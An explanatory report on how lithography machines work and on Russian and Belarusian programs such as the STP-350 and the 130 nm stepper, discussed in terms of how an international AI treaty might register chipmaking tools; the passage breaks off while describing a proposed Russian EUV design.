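# Lithography tool programs in Russia and other states outside the main vendors, and how an AI treaty could register them

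## What is a lithography tool, and why would an AI treaty care who builds one?

A lithography tool is a machine that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Mass-produced chips pass through such machines many times. Three companies make nearly all of the machines: ASML in the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon in Japan. China is building its own. A few much smaller programs exist elsewhere. The main one is a joint Russian and Belarusian program, which offers a machine that prints patterns 350 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) wide.

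These machines matter to AI policy because AI runs on chips. Several proposed international agreements would restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems, largely by tracking the specialised chips those systems need. How many chips a country could make depends partly on which lithography machines it owns. That is fairly easy to find out for ASML's customers, but harder for a state that builds its own machines and publishes little about them.

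### Printing a chip, layer by layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* describes the cycle that produces each layer. The chip factory, or fab, deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with resist. The lithography tool then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Its optics shrink the image, usually fourfold, and focus it on a small patch of the wafer called the field. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine then shifts the wafer and makes another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer. Next the fab bakes and develops the resist, etches away the film wherever the resist has left it bare, and sometimes fires ions into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour. It then strips off the remaining resist and begins again with the next film and mask.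 Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

Lithography tools are either steppers, which expose one whole field at a time, or scanners, which sweep a slit of light across the field while the mask and wafer move together. Scanning is mechanically harder because two heavy stages have to stay synchronized to within nanometres, but it lets the machine make small corrections as the slit travels. ASML says these corrections are why its newest 365 nm scanner images and aligns better than a stepper.

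### What the optics allow

Four numbers describe most of what a lithography tool can do. Two of them, the wavelength of the light and the numerical aperture of the lens, set how fine a pattern it can print. ASML gives the relation, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k1 × wavelength / NA

R is the resolution, best read as the half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated lines. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A fine pattern on the mask scatters light at steep angles, and the lens has to catch that light to rebuild the image on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths scatter less steeply, so the same lens can catch the light from a finer pattern. The coefficient k1 covers everything else, namely the resist, the design of the mask, and the angle at which light strikes it. The physical minimum for k1 is 0.25. At that value, two beams passing through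 opposite edges of the lens form the image, and light from any finer pattern would fall outside the lens.

Two ASML machines illustrate the formula. The XT:400L uses a mercury lamp at 365 nm (the i-line band) and a lens with an NA of up to 0.65. ASML lists a standard resolution of 350 nm, which gives a k1 of 350 × 0.65 / 365, or about 0.62. Lighting the mask from a ring instead of a full disc brings the resolution to 280 nm (k1 of 0.50), and a further high-resolution option brings it to 220 nm (0.39). The lamp and maximum aperture stay the same, so all of the improvement comes from lowering k1. The XT:860N uses a krypton fluoride excimer laser (a pulsed gas laser) at 248 nm and has an NA of 0.80. ASML rates it at 110 nm, which gives a k1 of about 0.355.

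Carrying k1 down to its floor shows where each kind of optics must stop in a single exposure.

| Light source | Wavelength | NA | Finest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp (XT:400L) | 365 nm | 0.65 | 140 nm |
| Krypton fluoride laser (XT:860N) | 248 nm | 0.80 | 78 nm |
| Argon fluoride laser, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
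| Extreme ultraviolet, "High NA" | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water, an NA above 1 is impossible, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. The 248 nm and 193 nm bands are together called deep ultraviolet (DUV). Most materials absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so EUV needs a different machine, whose optics are mirrors in a vacuum chamber, each with more than 100 reflective layers. These optics have a smaller NA than the best DUV lens, but the wavelength is about fourteen times shorter, so EUV machines can still print finer features.

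Resolution is an awkward basis for a list of machines because it depends on how the owner runs them. The XT:400L's rated resolution, for example, moves from 350 nm to 220 nm with an illumination setting and an optional extra. Wavelength and aperture are properties of the hardware, and an inspector could in principle confirm both.

### Overlay and throughput

The other two numbers are overlay and throughput. Overlay is the error in placing one printed layer on top of another. If a connection lands beside the wire it should touch, the chip fails, even if both patterns are sharp. ASML quotes an overlay of 20 nm or better for the XT:400L and 7.5 nm or better for the XT:860N, both less than a tenth of the size of the finest pattern the machine prints. A builder with a good lens but a poor wafer stage could therefore produce a machine that prints sharp lines but can't make working chips.

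Throughput is the number of wafers a tool exposes per hour, counting one layer per pass. ASML lists at least 230 wafers an hour for the standard XT:400L, 260 for the XT:860N and 220 for its main EUV model, the NXE:3800E. Output of finished wafers is much lower because each wafer needs many exposures. If a design needed, say, 40 exposures and one machine had to make them all, 260 passes an hour would yield six and a half finished wafers. Resolution and overlay determine which chips a machine can help make, and throughput determines how many. A laboratory instrument may print very fine patterns on a wafer or two a day and add nothing to a country's chip supply.

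### Multiple patterning, and why node labels mislead

Chipmakers can get below a machine's single-exposure limit by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. Suppose a layer needs lines at a half-pitch of 20 nm and the fab has only immersion DUV machines, whose limit is about 36 nm. The fab can split the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line. Each exposure then has to resolve a half-pitch of only 40 nm, and the second set of lines falls into the gaps left by the first, with some etching to thin the lines. This requires an extra pass through the machine, an extra mask and more processing steps, each of which can introduce defects. Overlay must also be far more accurate, because an error between two passes now distorts a single layer. If the second set lands 5 nm off, gaps that should all measure 20 nm alternate between 15 and 25 nm.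 EUV machines can usually print such layers in one exposure, which according to ASML also improves yield, the share of chips that work.

Multiple patterning is one reason to be careful with node labels. A node is the name of a chip process generation, such as 130 nm. In older generations the name was close to a real dimension on the chip, but in recent ones it doesn't match any dimension. According to the formula, EUV machines with an NA of 0.33 cannot print a half-pitch below about 10 nm in one exposure, yet Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* credits them with making the 5 nm and 3 nm generations possible.

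The label also describes a whole process, which uses many kinds of machine. Immersion DUV tools still print most of the layers on every advanced chip, and even older equipment can print the least demanding ones. The figures in "350 nm machine" and "3 nm chip" are both in nanometres but are otherwise barely comparable. A list that recorded only each machine's node would leave out most of the useful information.

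### Who makes the machines, and which ones print AI chips

ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware, and is the only company selling EUV machines. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of 327 lithography systems that year, 48 of them EUV and 279 at longer wavelengths. Nikon sold 27 machines for chipmaking in the year to March 2026, including refurbished ones: 20 i-line machines, four at 248 nm, three at 193 nm without immersion, and no immersion machines. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Nikon was once a fierce competitor of ASML and that its management hopes to regain some of the 193 nm business. Canon sells lithography equipment alongside printers, cameras and medical devices, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and in early 2026 it noted a sharp rise in memory makers' willingness to invest in lithography equipment.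 The German company Zeiss has provided the optics for every ASML system since the late 1980s. From here on, "main vendors" means ASML, Nikon and Canon, together with their suppliers of lenses and light sources.

The most advanced AI chips depend on EUV for their finest layers, and VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* found that all of them contain semiconductors made with it. AI chips can also be made without EUV. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its main customer Huawei cannot buy EUV machines, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes them repurposing older immersion DUV tools instead and producing a fraction of the American-led industry's output. Today's AI chips are therefore made with two classes of machine, EUV and immersion DUV, and ASML made nearly all of the newer ones.

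This concentration makes monitoring look feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that a treaty body could today keep newly made AI chips under control, because so few firms would need watching. ASML alone makes EUV machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. In the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not the politics, which would surely be harder.

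A single vendor's records can give a treaty body a count of machines to check, as an episode from June 2026 shows. Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared an EUV machine had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). An internal ASML presentation, described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, listed 314 EUV systems operating worldwide, with another 26 retired and none in China. A treaty body would want to check these figures because they are the company's own, and the machines' weight of 180 tons each should make that easier.

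The same episode shows the limit of a vendor's count, which covers only the machines the vendor sold. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China, and no ASML document would list that machine.

### The registry and its baseline

A registry here means a treaty body's list of lithography tools, with their location, capability and status. Earlier work on AI agreements has outlined the idea. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes a treaty under which states tell an international organisation which advanced AI chips they hold, along with each chip's location, capabilities and serial identifier. States must also report the machines used to make the chips, and keep all this information up to date. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024),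 wrote that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab to work out the most chips it can produce. As in the division shown above, machines times passes per hour, divided by exposures per wafer, gives a ceiling on finished wafers, and the operator of a fab that reports far less would have to explain the gap. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), proposed inspections, including inventory audits, to check that fabs have the capacity they claim.

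A registry's baseline is the first agreed account of what a state has, against which inspectors check later changes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing computing capacity to enter a control regime in this way, through declarations that states make when they join. A baseline may contain an incorrect entry, such as the wrong aperture for a machine, which inspectors can settle with a visit. It may also omit a machine entirely, and visits to the declared sites will not reveal that. Completeness is therefore much harder to establish than the accuracy of the entries. An omission also tends to last, because every later check compares the state's holdings with the same incomplete list.

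Lithography tools last for decades, which makes the baseline harder to establish. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many of them have been resold by their first owners. The company plans to keep its PAS 5500 line, introduced in the early 1990s, running until at least 2035. A baseline that covered older machines would have to go back decades and trace them through several owners.

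How much this matters now is debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, and that treaty inspectors would struggle to find hidden computing facilities long before hidden fabs became a problem. They think tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls later, as the computing power needed for dangerous systems falls.

For machines from the main vendors, a treaty body could at least check a state's declaration against records that the state does not control. ASML and Nikon publish unit sales by type of light source, and their internal sales records must list each machine and its buyer. Model numbers also help. An inspector who reads "XT:860N" in an entry would know what wavelength, aperture, overlay and throughput to expect, because ASML publishes these specifications and builds the model to a standard. Servicing also leaves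 records in the Netherlands, because ASML sends engineers and parts to customers' fabs year after year. It earned €8.2 billion from service and field upgrades in 2025.

A small domestic maker offers none of these. It may build machines one at a time, to order, under project names that change between announcements, so two press reports could describe the same machine or two different ones. It has few buyers, perhaps a single state-owned fab, and no foreign investors who expect quarterly sales figures. Its own engineers do the repairs. When a machine is built, installed and maintained inside one country, every document about it is held by firms and agencies that answer to the government whose declaration the inspectors are trying to check.

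## What lithography machines have Russia and Belarus built?

The joint Russian and Belarusian program consists mainly of two machines. The Progress STP-350 prints 350 nm patterns, is on sale, and should reach its first buyer in December 2026. The second machine, for the 130 nm generation, is a prototype, and Russia's industry ministry planned to finish testing it by the end of 2026. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), a company in Moscow's chipmaking district, runs both projects with Planar, an equipment maker in Minsk.

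Much of the expertise is in Belarus. *Чипы без ASML* (Dexter, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites the consultant Roman Tinyaev as saying that Belarus's Planar has kept an engineering tradition alive since Soviet times, while Russia orders the equipment, integrates it and pays for its development.

### Planar's earlier machines

www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd* (2025) reports how ZNTC's press service presented the STP-350. It compared the new machine with an earlier one that had a field of 3.2 × 3.2 mm and took wafers of up to 150 mm. Those figures suggest a Soviet relic, but they match the EM-5784, a specialised stepper that Planar was still promoting in 2018.

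The EM-5784 is designed to print a unique code on each chip for electronic tags, as three of Planar's engineers, Плебанович, Аваков и Карлов (2018), explain in *Динамичное изменение топологии микросхем*. An ordinary stepper prints the same pattern everywhere, so the manufacturer has to write the codes electrically during testing, which takes about 36 hours for a 200 mm wafer. The EM-5784 uses a mask with many small fragments. The machine moves the mask on a precision table, closes blades around one fragment, prints it and goes on to the next, so every tag's pattern includes its own code. A 3.2 mm field is big enough because the tags are tiny.

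Planar's ordinary stepper, which prints 800 nm patterns, is a better comparison for the STP-350. Two Planar engineers, Плебанович and Воронин (2017), report in *Комплект оборудования ОАО "КБТЭМ-ОМО" для проекционной субмикронной литографии* that the current version, the EM-5084B1, has a 16 × 16 mm field and takes wafers of up to 200 mm. The STP-350 takes the same wafers and has less than twice the field area. Its advance is to combine a large field with 350 nm resolution, which Planar already had in separate machines.

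Any count of Russia's lithography machines should also include the older steppers. In *Площадка, где можно опробовать оборудование для микроэлектроники в реальных производственных условиях*, Ковалевский (2022) describes a visit to Planar's demonstration centre, where the company's deputy director said it had already delivered more than 20 of the 800 nm steppers to Russia. Reports about Russia's "first" lithography machine tend to leave these out, presumably because a Belarusian company built them.

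Planar also sells laser pattern generators, which need no mask. They draw the circuit from a computer file, either on a blank mask or directly on a wafer. The EM-5289B writes 350 nm features on wafers, and the EM-5189-02 writes 600 nm ones. They are very slow. *Оптико-механическое оборудование для бездефектного изготовления фотошаблонов* (Аваков, Дрогун and colleagues, 2016) reports that the EM-5189-02 takes 70 minutes to write a 100 × 100 mm area on a mask. At that speed, one layer on a 150 mm wafer would take about two hours, which is fast enough for trying out a design but too slow for a fab's regular production.

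Planar's best products are for making masks. Its laser system for repairing them works down to the 22 nm generation, according to Ковалевский's report. The American mask maker Photronics and its joint venture with Japan's Dai Nippon each took one, and three more went to mainland China and Taiwan. Russia is now funding more mask tools at Planar, including a pattern generator for the 90 to 65 nm generations. Dexter expects most of the set in 2026 and the last machine in 2027. These tools draw, inspect and correct masks but do not print chips. Planar has no 65 nm stepper, although the headline of Dexter's article, which refers to equipment for 65 nm chips, could suggest otherwise.

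Steppers are harder for Planar to make than mask equipment because of the lens. Planar's general director, Sergei Avakov, told Ковалевский that developing a new generation of mask equipment costs about twice as much as setting up its production. For steppers, he said, setting up production costs five to ten times as much as development, mostly because grinding, assembling and centring the elements of a large-aperture lens requires a lot of new machinery. The investment pays off only if the company builds many machines. Planar was then preparing to assemble lenses for full-field steppers at 350 and 130 nm, and planned to finish in 2025 and 2026.

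### The Progress STP-350

ZNTC announced that it had completed the 350 nm machine in March 2025, within Planar's schedule. The machine has a 22 × 22 mm field and takes 150 or 200 mm wafers. *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (Dexter, 2026) gives a throughput of up to 63 wafers an hour at 150 mm and 43 at 200 mm.

The larger field makes this throughput possible. A 150 mm wafer fits about 37 fields of 22 × 22 mm, ignoring the incomplete ones at the edge, but about 1,700 of 3.2 × 3.2 mm. The two published throughputs fit a simple model in which the machine spends a little over 20 seconds loading and aligning each wafer and just under a second on each field. At that pace, a machine with the smaller field would need nearly half an hour per wafer. Field size also limits chip size. A chip printed in one 3.2 mm field can cover at most about 10 square millimetres, compared with 484 for the STP-350.

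The STP-350 is slow by the main vendors' standards. ASML lists at least 230 wafers an hour for its XT:400L, which has the same rated resolution. If those are 300 mm wafers, the largest size in general use, the ASML machine exposes about twelve times as much wafer area an hour as the STP-350. Canon's closest match is a 350 nm stepper with a 26 × 33 mm field, nearly 80% larger than the STP-350's, and an overlay of 15 nm.

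The published figures for the STP-350 include neither overlay nor numerical aperture (NA), and only the NA can be estimated from resolution. Canon's stepper reaches 350 nm with an NA of at most 0.57, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.55. If the STP-350 works at a k1 between 0.55 and 0.6, its lens needs an NA of roughly 0.56 to 0.63.

### The light source

Reports disagree about the machine's light source. www1.ru gives a wavelength of 365 nm, which mercury lamps emit. But its article *With a resolution of 350 nm* (2025) reports that ZNTC used a solid-state laser instead of a lamp, and Dexter's account of the first sale agrees. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* noted that the makers had not disclosed the laser's wavelength or power, and suggested that a frequency-tripled laser operating at around 365 nm could work.

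The usual laser of this kind emits infrared light at 1,064 nm. Tripling the frequency divides the wavelength by three, which gives 354.7 nm. Planar's EM-5784 uses a solid-state laser at this wavelength and has a resolution of 350 nm. The company uses band names loosely. In 2022 its representatives described their small-field 350 nm stepper, apparently the EM-5784, as an i-line machine, although the i-line is at 365 nm. They also put the 800 nm stepper in the g-line band, at 436 nm, but its 2017 specification gives a wavelength of 404 nm.

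Most likely, therefore, the STP-350 has a 354.7 nm laser and "365 nm" is a label for its class, but ZNTC has not confirmed this. The 3% shorter wavelength makes the printed pattern only 3% finer. The difference would matter more in a registry, because an inspector expecting a lamp would find a laser.

Planar had practical reasons to switch from the mercury lamp to the laser. In the comparison by Плебанович and Воронин, the laser delivers 28 watts of useful light and draws 1,700 watts, while the lamp delivers 12 watts and draws 2,500. The laser lasts 22,500 hours, compared with 1,500 for the lamp. Its light also covers a narrower band of wavelengths, 18 picometres instead of 5,000. This should simplify the lens, because glass bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount.

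### Two buyers

The base price is 392 million roubles before tax. The buyer can pay 561 million to also get extended service and five more years of warranty. ZNTC asks for half the price in advance and then needs about 18 months to build and deliver the machine. According to Dexter, comparable foreign equipment costs 40 to 60% more.

In the first contract to become public, ZNTC agreed in September 2025 to supply, install and commission a machine for Industry Solutions, part of the large Russian chipmaking group Element. www1.ru reported the agreement, which was made at the Microelectronics 2025 forum. CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026) reports that the first machine will go to a different buyer in December 2026. That buyer is Mapper, a Moscow factory that belongs to the state corporation Rostec. CNews, a Russian technology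 news outlet, cited sources close to the company and the industry ministry. ZNTC declined to comment, and neither buyer responded. A ZNTC production manager had said publicly earlier in the year that there were two commercial contracts.

There was no public report by early December 2026 that Mapper had received its machine. The Element company will probably wait longer. If it paid its advance when it signed, its 18-month delivery period ends in about March 2027.

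Mapper is an odd first customer for the STP-350. It makes micro-electromechanical systems, which are sensors and other small devices with parts etched from silicon, and is part of a project to make infrared detectors for drones and thermal cameras. It uses 100 mm wafers, but the STP-350 takes 150 and 200 mm ones. Either ZNTC has adapted the machine or Mapper plans to change its wafer size, which would mean adapting or replacing much of its other equipment. Mapper's factory is also small, with about 70 specialists and a capacity of up to 5,000 wafers a year. Even if each wafer needed ten exposures, the STP-350 could finish a full year's exposures in about 800 hours, or 33 days of continuous running.

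This first sale will therefore show whether ZNTC can deliver and install a machine, but little about how well the STP-350 works under constant use in a fab. The larger Russian chipmakers may have limited use for it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Mikron and Angstrem work at 250 to 90 nm and could use a 350 nm machine only for a chip's less demanding layers. Power electronics, car parts and industrial equipment are more natural markets.

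### The 130 nm contract

Development of the 130 nm machine began with a state contract dated 2 December 2021. CNews' *Производитель первого российского литографа оштрафован на сотню миллионов за срыв сроков* (2026) gives the contract's price as 5.55 billion roubles and its end date as 31 December 2026. The contract covers a machine that projects circuit patterns onto wafers using light at 193 and 248 nm, and divides the work into stages.

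ZNTC was late with the third stage. It was supposed to notify the ministry by 11 March 2026 that the work was ready, and to complete the stage by 31 March. It sent the notice on 10 July, and the two sides signed the acceptance document on 7 August. The ministry then demanded a penalty of 138.97 million roubles. ZNTC's head, Anatoly Kovalev, blamed the delay on foreign suppliers' response to the European Union's sanctions on ZNTC, and said the project as a whole would finish on time.

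An amendment of October 2026 sets one possible fine at 0.25% of the third stage's price, or 6.15 million roubles, so the stage must have cost about 2.46 billion roubles, some 44% of the whole contract. The penalty comes to less than 6% of the stage's price. It is a real cost to ZNTC, but the ministry does not seem to be giving up on its contractor, since the same amendment lets ZNTC receive 80% of a stage's price in advance.

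CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026) describes what the ministry accepted in August. ZNTC had made two prototype 193 nm lasers, a set of masks and test structures, and a stand for measuring the quality of lenses at their working wavelengths. It had also worked out the basic printing processes. The machine is a stepper for wafers of up to 200 mm. The August document closed one stage of a development contract, and the machine's acceptance tests came later. Several headlines nevertheless treated the document as proof of a finished machine.

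### Lassard's lasers

The two excimer lasers come from Lassard, a Moscow group. Soviet physicists built the first excimer laser around 1970, but Russia never mass-produced the powerful versions that lithography needs. Frontier India's *Russia Just Built a Laser It Once Invented* describes a long standstill in which Lassard had no Russian lithography machine to test a laser in, and builders of such machines had no Russian laser. Lassard started work in 2021, and its subsidiary Optosystems had two demonstration models by 2023. Officials visiting in September 2024 also found two samples, and the 2026 announcements again concern two prototypes. These could be the same pair at different stages of development, or as many as six separate lasers.

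Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said in September 2026 that the lasers had been tested and that the United States and Japan are the only other countries that make lasers of this class. Lassard plans to start series production after 2026 and make at least five lasers a year. It still imports some of the optical materials.

According to contract papers described in CNews' November report, engineers were to adjust a prototype laser at NM-Tech, a Zelenograd company, and the stepper at ZNTC. There are two lasers, so each site may have one. It is unclear how long the laser and stepper have worked together as a single machine. The August report mentions basic processes worked out on the machine, which suggests that it has printed something, but it is unknown how well it printed or on how many wafers.

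### The acceptance tests

Alikhanov said on 28 September 2026 that the acceptance tests would start that autumn and end before the new year, according to РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026). The first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said the same day that Russia and Belarus had together made a prototype with its own excimer laser, as Life.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия создали первый литограф на 130 нанометров* (2026) reported. A week later, Shilov's *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* (2026) described the machine as undergoing internal testing.

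No test results were public by early December. The most recent news of the machine, the November article about the penalty, includes Kovalev's assurance that the project would finish on time but nothing else about the tests. The contract runs until 31 December, so the ministry could still receive the work on schedule, grant an extension or impose another penalty.

ZNTC plans to begin series deliveries of its 130 nm machine in 2027, while Shilov considers volume production unlikely before 2029. The STP-350's schedule suggests the later date is more likely. Its development ended in March 2025, and its first delivery was planned for December 2026, 21 months later. If the 130 nm machine is accepted in December 2026, the same interval would put its first delivery in September 2028. To deliver in 2027, ZNTC would have to build it in much less than the 18 months it quotes for the simpler STP-350,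 or start building before the tests are over.

### What a 193 nm source allows

This machine has more room to improve than its 130 nm label suggests, because the prototype lasers emit 193 nm light. Chipmakers can print the 130 nm generation with the longer 248 nm wavelength, which the contract also covers. The aperture of the lens does not seem to be public, but the Rayleigh formula from the previous section gives a range for it if 130 nm is the half-pitch, which is roughly right for chips of that generation.

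The formula can be rearranged as NA = k1 × wavelength / R. To print 130 nm features at a k1 of 0.4, the lens needs an NA of 0.4 × 193 / 130, or about 0.59. With 248 nm light it would need about 0.76. Lowering k1 to 0.3 would let the same 193 nm lens print features of 0.3 × 193 / 0.594, or about 97 nm.

The starting value of 0.4 is hard to achieve, though. Аваков and colleagues write that masks with only dark and clear areas work at a k1 of 0.6 or more. Lower values require masks that shift the phase of the light to sharpen the image, along with small corrections to the shapes. At 0.4 and below, mask makers have to etch the phase shifts into the quartz. According to the same article, a set of 27 masks for the 90 nm generation could cost up to a million euros. ZNTC might well have chosen a larger lens so that it could use simpler masks, which would also leave more room to print finer features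 later.

| k1 at which the machine prints 130 nm | NA needed with 248 nm light | NA needed with 193 nm light | Half-pitch of that 193 nm lens at k1 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.14 (impossible without immersion) | 0.89 | 65 nm |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 78 nm |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 97 nm |

Two prototypes both labeled "130 nm" could therefore differ by half in the finest pattern they might eventually print. We could tell which kind this one is if we knew its aperture.

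Planar's EM-5784 already covers an NA of 0.59, with a lens adjustable from 0.45 to 0.61, but that lens works at 354.7 nm and images a field only 3.2 mm across. A field like the STP-350's has 47 times the area, and the lens has to keep the image sharp over all of it. Most optical glass absorbs light at 193 nm, so designers are limited to a few materials such as fused silica and calcium fluoride. Tiny surface errors also degrade the image more at shorter wavelengths.

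Making chips at these sizes also requires accurate overlay. Chips of that era commonly allowed an overlay error of about a third of the half-pitch, or roughly 43 nm for the 130 nm generation and 32 nm for a half-pitch of 97 nm. Planar's published figures are for older machines. The random part of the EM-5084B1's overlay error is ±100 nm, and the EM-5784 places its fragments to within 50 nm. The new stepper has to do better than either to meet its own specification. ZNTC has not published a measured overlay for it, so 97 nm is only what the optics would permit.

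### The 90 nm scanner and the electron-beam prototypes

The next step in the plan is a scanner for the 90 nm generation. In September 2026 Alikhanov said the technical specification was ready and the ministry was choosing a contractor. ZNTC is an obvious candidate, since it had talked a year earlier about moving on to fully localised 90 nm machines. The scanner has not been built yet. Building one would be a change of method for Planar and ZNTC. A scanner's lens is easier to make than a stepper's, because it needs a good image only across the slit. The synchronized stages would probably be new to both companies, since published accounts of their machines describe only steppers and pattern generators. The optics alone would not require a new light source, since 193 nm light can print a 90 nm half-pitch with an NA of 0.75 and a k1 of 0.35. Russia's separate plan for an EUV machine relies on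 other institutes.

ZNTC has also built prototypes of an electron-beam machine for 150 nm patterns. CNews learned of them from a June 2026 tender for transporting them and reported in July that they were under test (*В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов*, 2026). Such a machine steers a narrow beam of electrons over the resist and draws the pattern bit by bit, without a mask. It can make masks for other machines or write a design directly on a wafer. It can therefore produce 150 nm chips, as *Россия создала собственный литограф, он позволяет выпускать 150-нанометровые чипы* (Dexter, 2026) reports, but only as samples or in very small batches, because drawing every feature in turn takes far too long for mass production. Its main value to the program is probably in making masks.

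### From prototype to working fab

Officials and journalists say a machine has been "created" at very different stages of its development. A prototype shows that its builders can make the parts work together at least once. An accepted prototype has also met the customer's written specification in a test. A series product has a price, a delivery time and buyers. A tool in a working fab prints wafers for sale, and only a tool at this stage adds to a country's chip supply.

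| Machine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planar 800 nm stepper | Series product; more than 20 delivered to Russia by 2022 |
| Progress STP-350 | Series product with two contracts; no reported delivery |
| 130 nm stepper | Prototype; third stage of the contract accepted, result of the machine's own tests not public |
| 150 nm electron-beam machine | Prototypes under test |
| 90 nm scanner | Specification only |

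Of the new machines, the STP-350 has the strongest claim to acceptance. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that it had passed official inspections, and ZNTC said that trials at a production site had confirmed its parameters. Both statements rely on information from the builders and their government customer. An outside buyer's experience would be better evidence, but none will be available until the first delivery.

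### How many machines Russia might need

Frontier India writes that Russia will need 15 to 25 of the 130 nm machines over the next five to seven years, at about 542 million roubles each. It names no source for either figure. The estimate of demand could come from the ministry, ZNTC's own sales plan or a consultant, and how much to trust it depends on which. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes machines for new fabs or only replacements in existing ones.

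The figure is at least consistent with the rest of the plan. It works out to between two and five machines a year, and Lassard's proposed output of at least five lasers a year would cover that. Total sales would be 8 to 14 billion roubles.

That is little money for a stepper program, if Avakov's rule of thumb holds. By that rule, setting up production would cost 28 to 56 billion roubles, five to ten times the 5.55 billion of the development contract. The comparison is crude, because the contract also covers lasers and masks and may already include some production equipment. But even half the lower figure would use up everything that 25 machines could earn. On these numbers, ZNTC and Planar could not recover the investment from Russian buyers, and the state would have to keep paying for the machines as a matter of policy.

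## Could Russia's plan for an EUV machine work?

Two institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences want to build a lithography machine that prints with EUV light at 11.2 nm, instead of the 13.5 nm that ASML uses. The physics looks sound, and they could probably build a slow demonstration machine. A machine for mass production is much less likely. It would need a laser more than three times as powerful as the one they had in 2024, mirrors about four times more accurate than those they described that year, and far better wafer stages than Russia or Belarus has shown.

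The idea comes from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod. Nikolai Chkhalo, a physicist there, explained the design in *New concept for the development of high-performance X-ray lithography* (2024) and estimated that such a machine could expose 60 wafers an hour. He calls the method X-ray lithography, but he means the same band of light as EUV.

### Why not copy ASML?

Chkhalo's institute worked with ASML and its lens maker Zeiss from the mid-1990s until 2014. It supplied thin protective films for ASML's experimental machines, and the partners took out about 20 joint patents. ASML also used one of the institute's calibrated detectors as a standard for comparing light sources from different developers. *Research and development in short-wave radiation sources for new-generation lithography* (Koshelev, Banine and Salashchenko, 2007) records that the institute and ASML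 reported on their work at the same academy session in 2007. The institute later built Russia's first experimental 13.5 nm lithography stand, with a design resolution of 30 nm.

After all this, Chkhalo is convinced that a copy of ASML's machine would fail, and he blames the light source for most of the difficulty. In that source, a 21.5 kW carbon dioxide laser hits droplets of tin about 30 micrometres across. The tin turns into plasma and emits 13.5 nm light. The laser system fills a whole floor, and the installation draws more than a megawatt. Almost a kilogram of tin enters the machine every day, and a film of it only nanometres thick can ruin a mirror. ASML uses hydrogen to carry the tin away, but hydrogen attacks many materials. The collector, the large mirror that gathers light from the plasma, still has to be changed about every two weeks. (Chkhalo takes that interval from a 2014 paper,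 so it is probably out of date.)

The collector also loses light. About a tenth of the laser's power scatters off the plasma and onto the collector. ASML gives the collector a grating that diverts this laser light to keep its heat out of the rest of the machine, but the grating helps lower the collector's EUV reflectivity to 41%. The optics receive 250 W of EUV light, less than 1.2% of the laser's power.

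Chkhalo also doubts that any one country could repeat the project. The United States and Japan started earlier and ended up making components for ASML, which succeeded by combining the best parts from around the world. Russia doesn't even have an experimental carbon dioxide laser of the right kind.

An EUV machine costs more than €300 million, and Chkhalo counts only five chipmakers that have bought any. He argues that price matters even for military chips. Even with older lithography, he writes, the cost of a chip varies by a factor of 100,000 depending on how many are made, and a chip made in a small batch can cost more than the equipment it goes into.

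### Xenon, beryllium and a smaller lens

Chkhalo's design replaces the tin with xenon, which flows continuously from a supersonic nozzle. A solid-state laser heats the jet until it emits light at about 11.2 nm. Xenon is inert and cannot coat the mirrors, so the machine needs no hydrogen to clean tin off them. It also needs no droplet generator or system for hitting each droplet at the right moment. Chkhalo expects the whole machine to draw around 100 kW.

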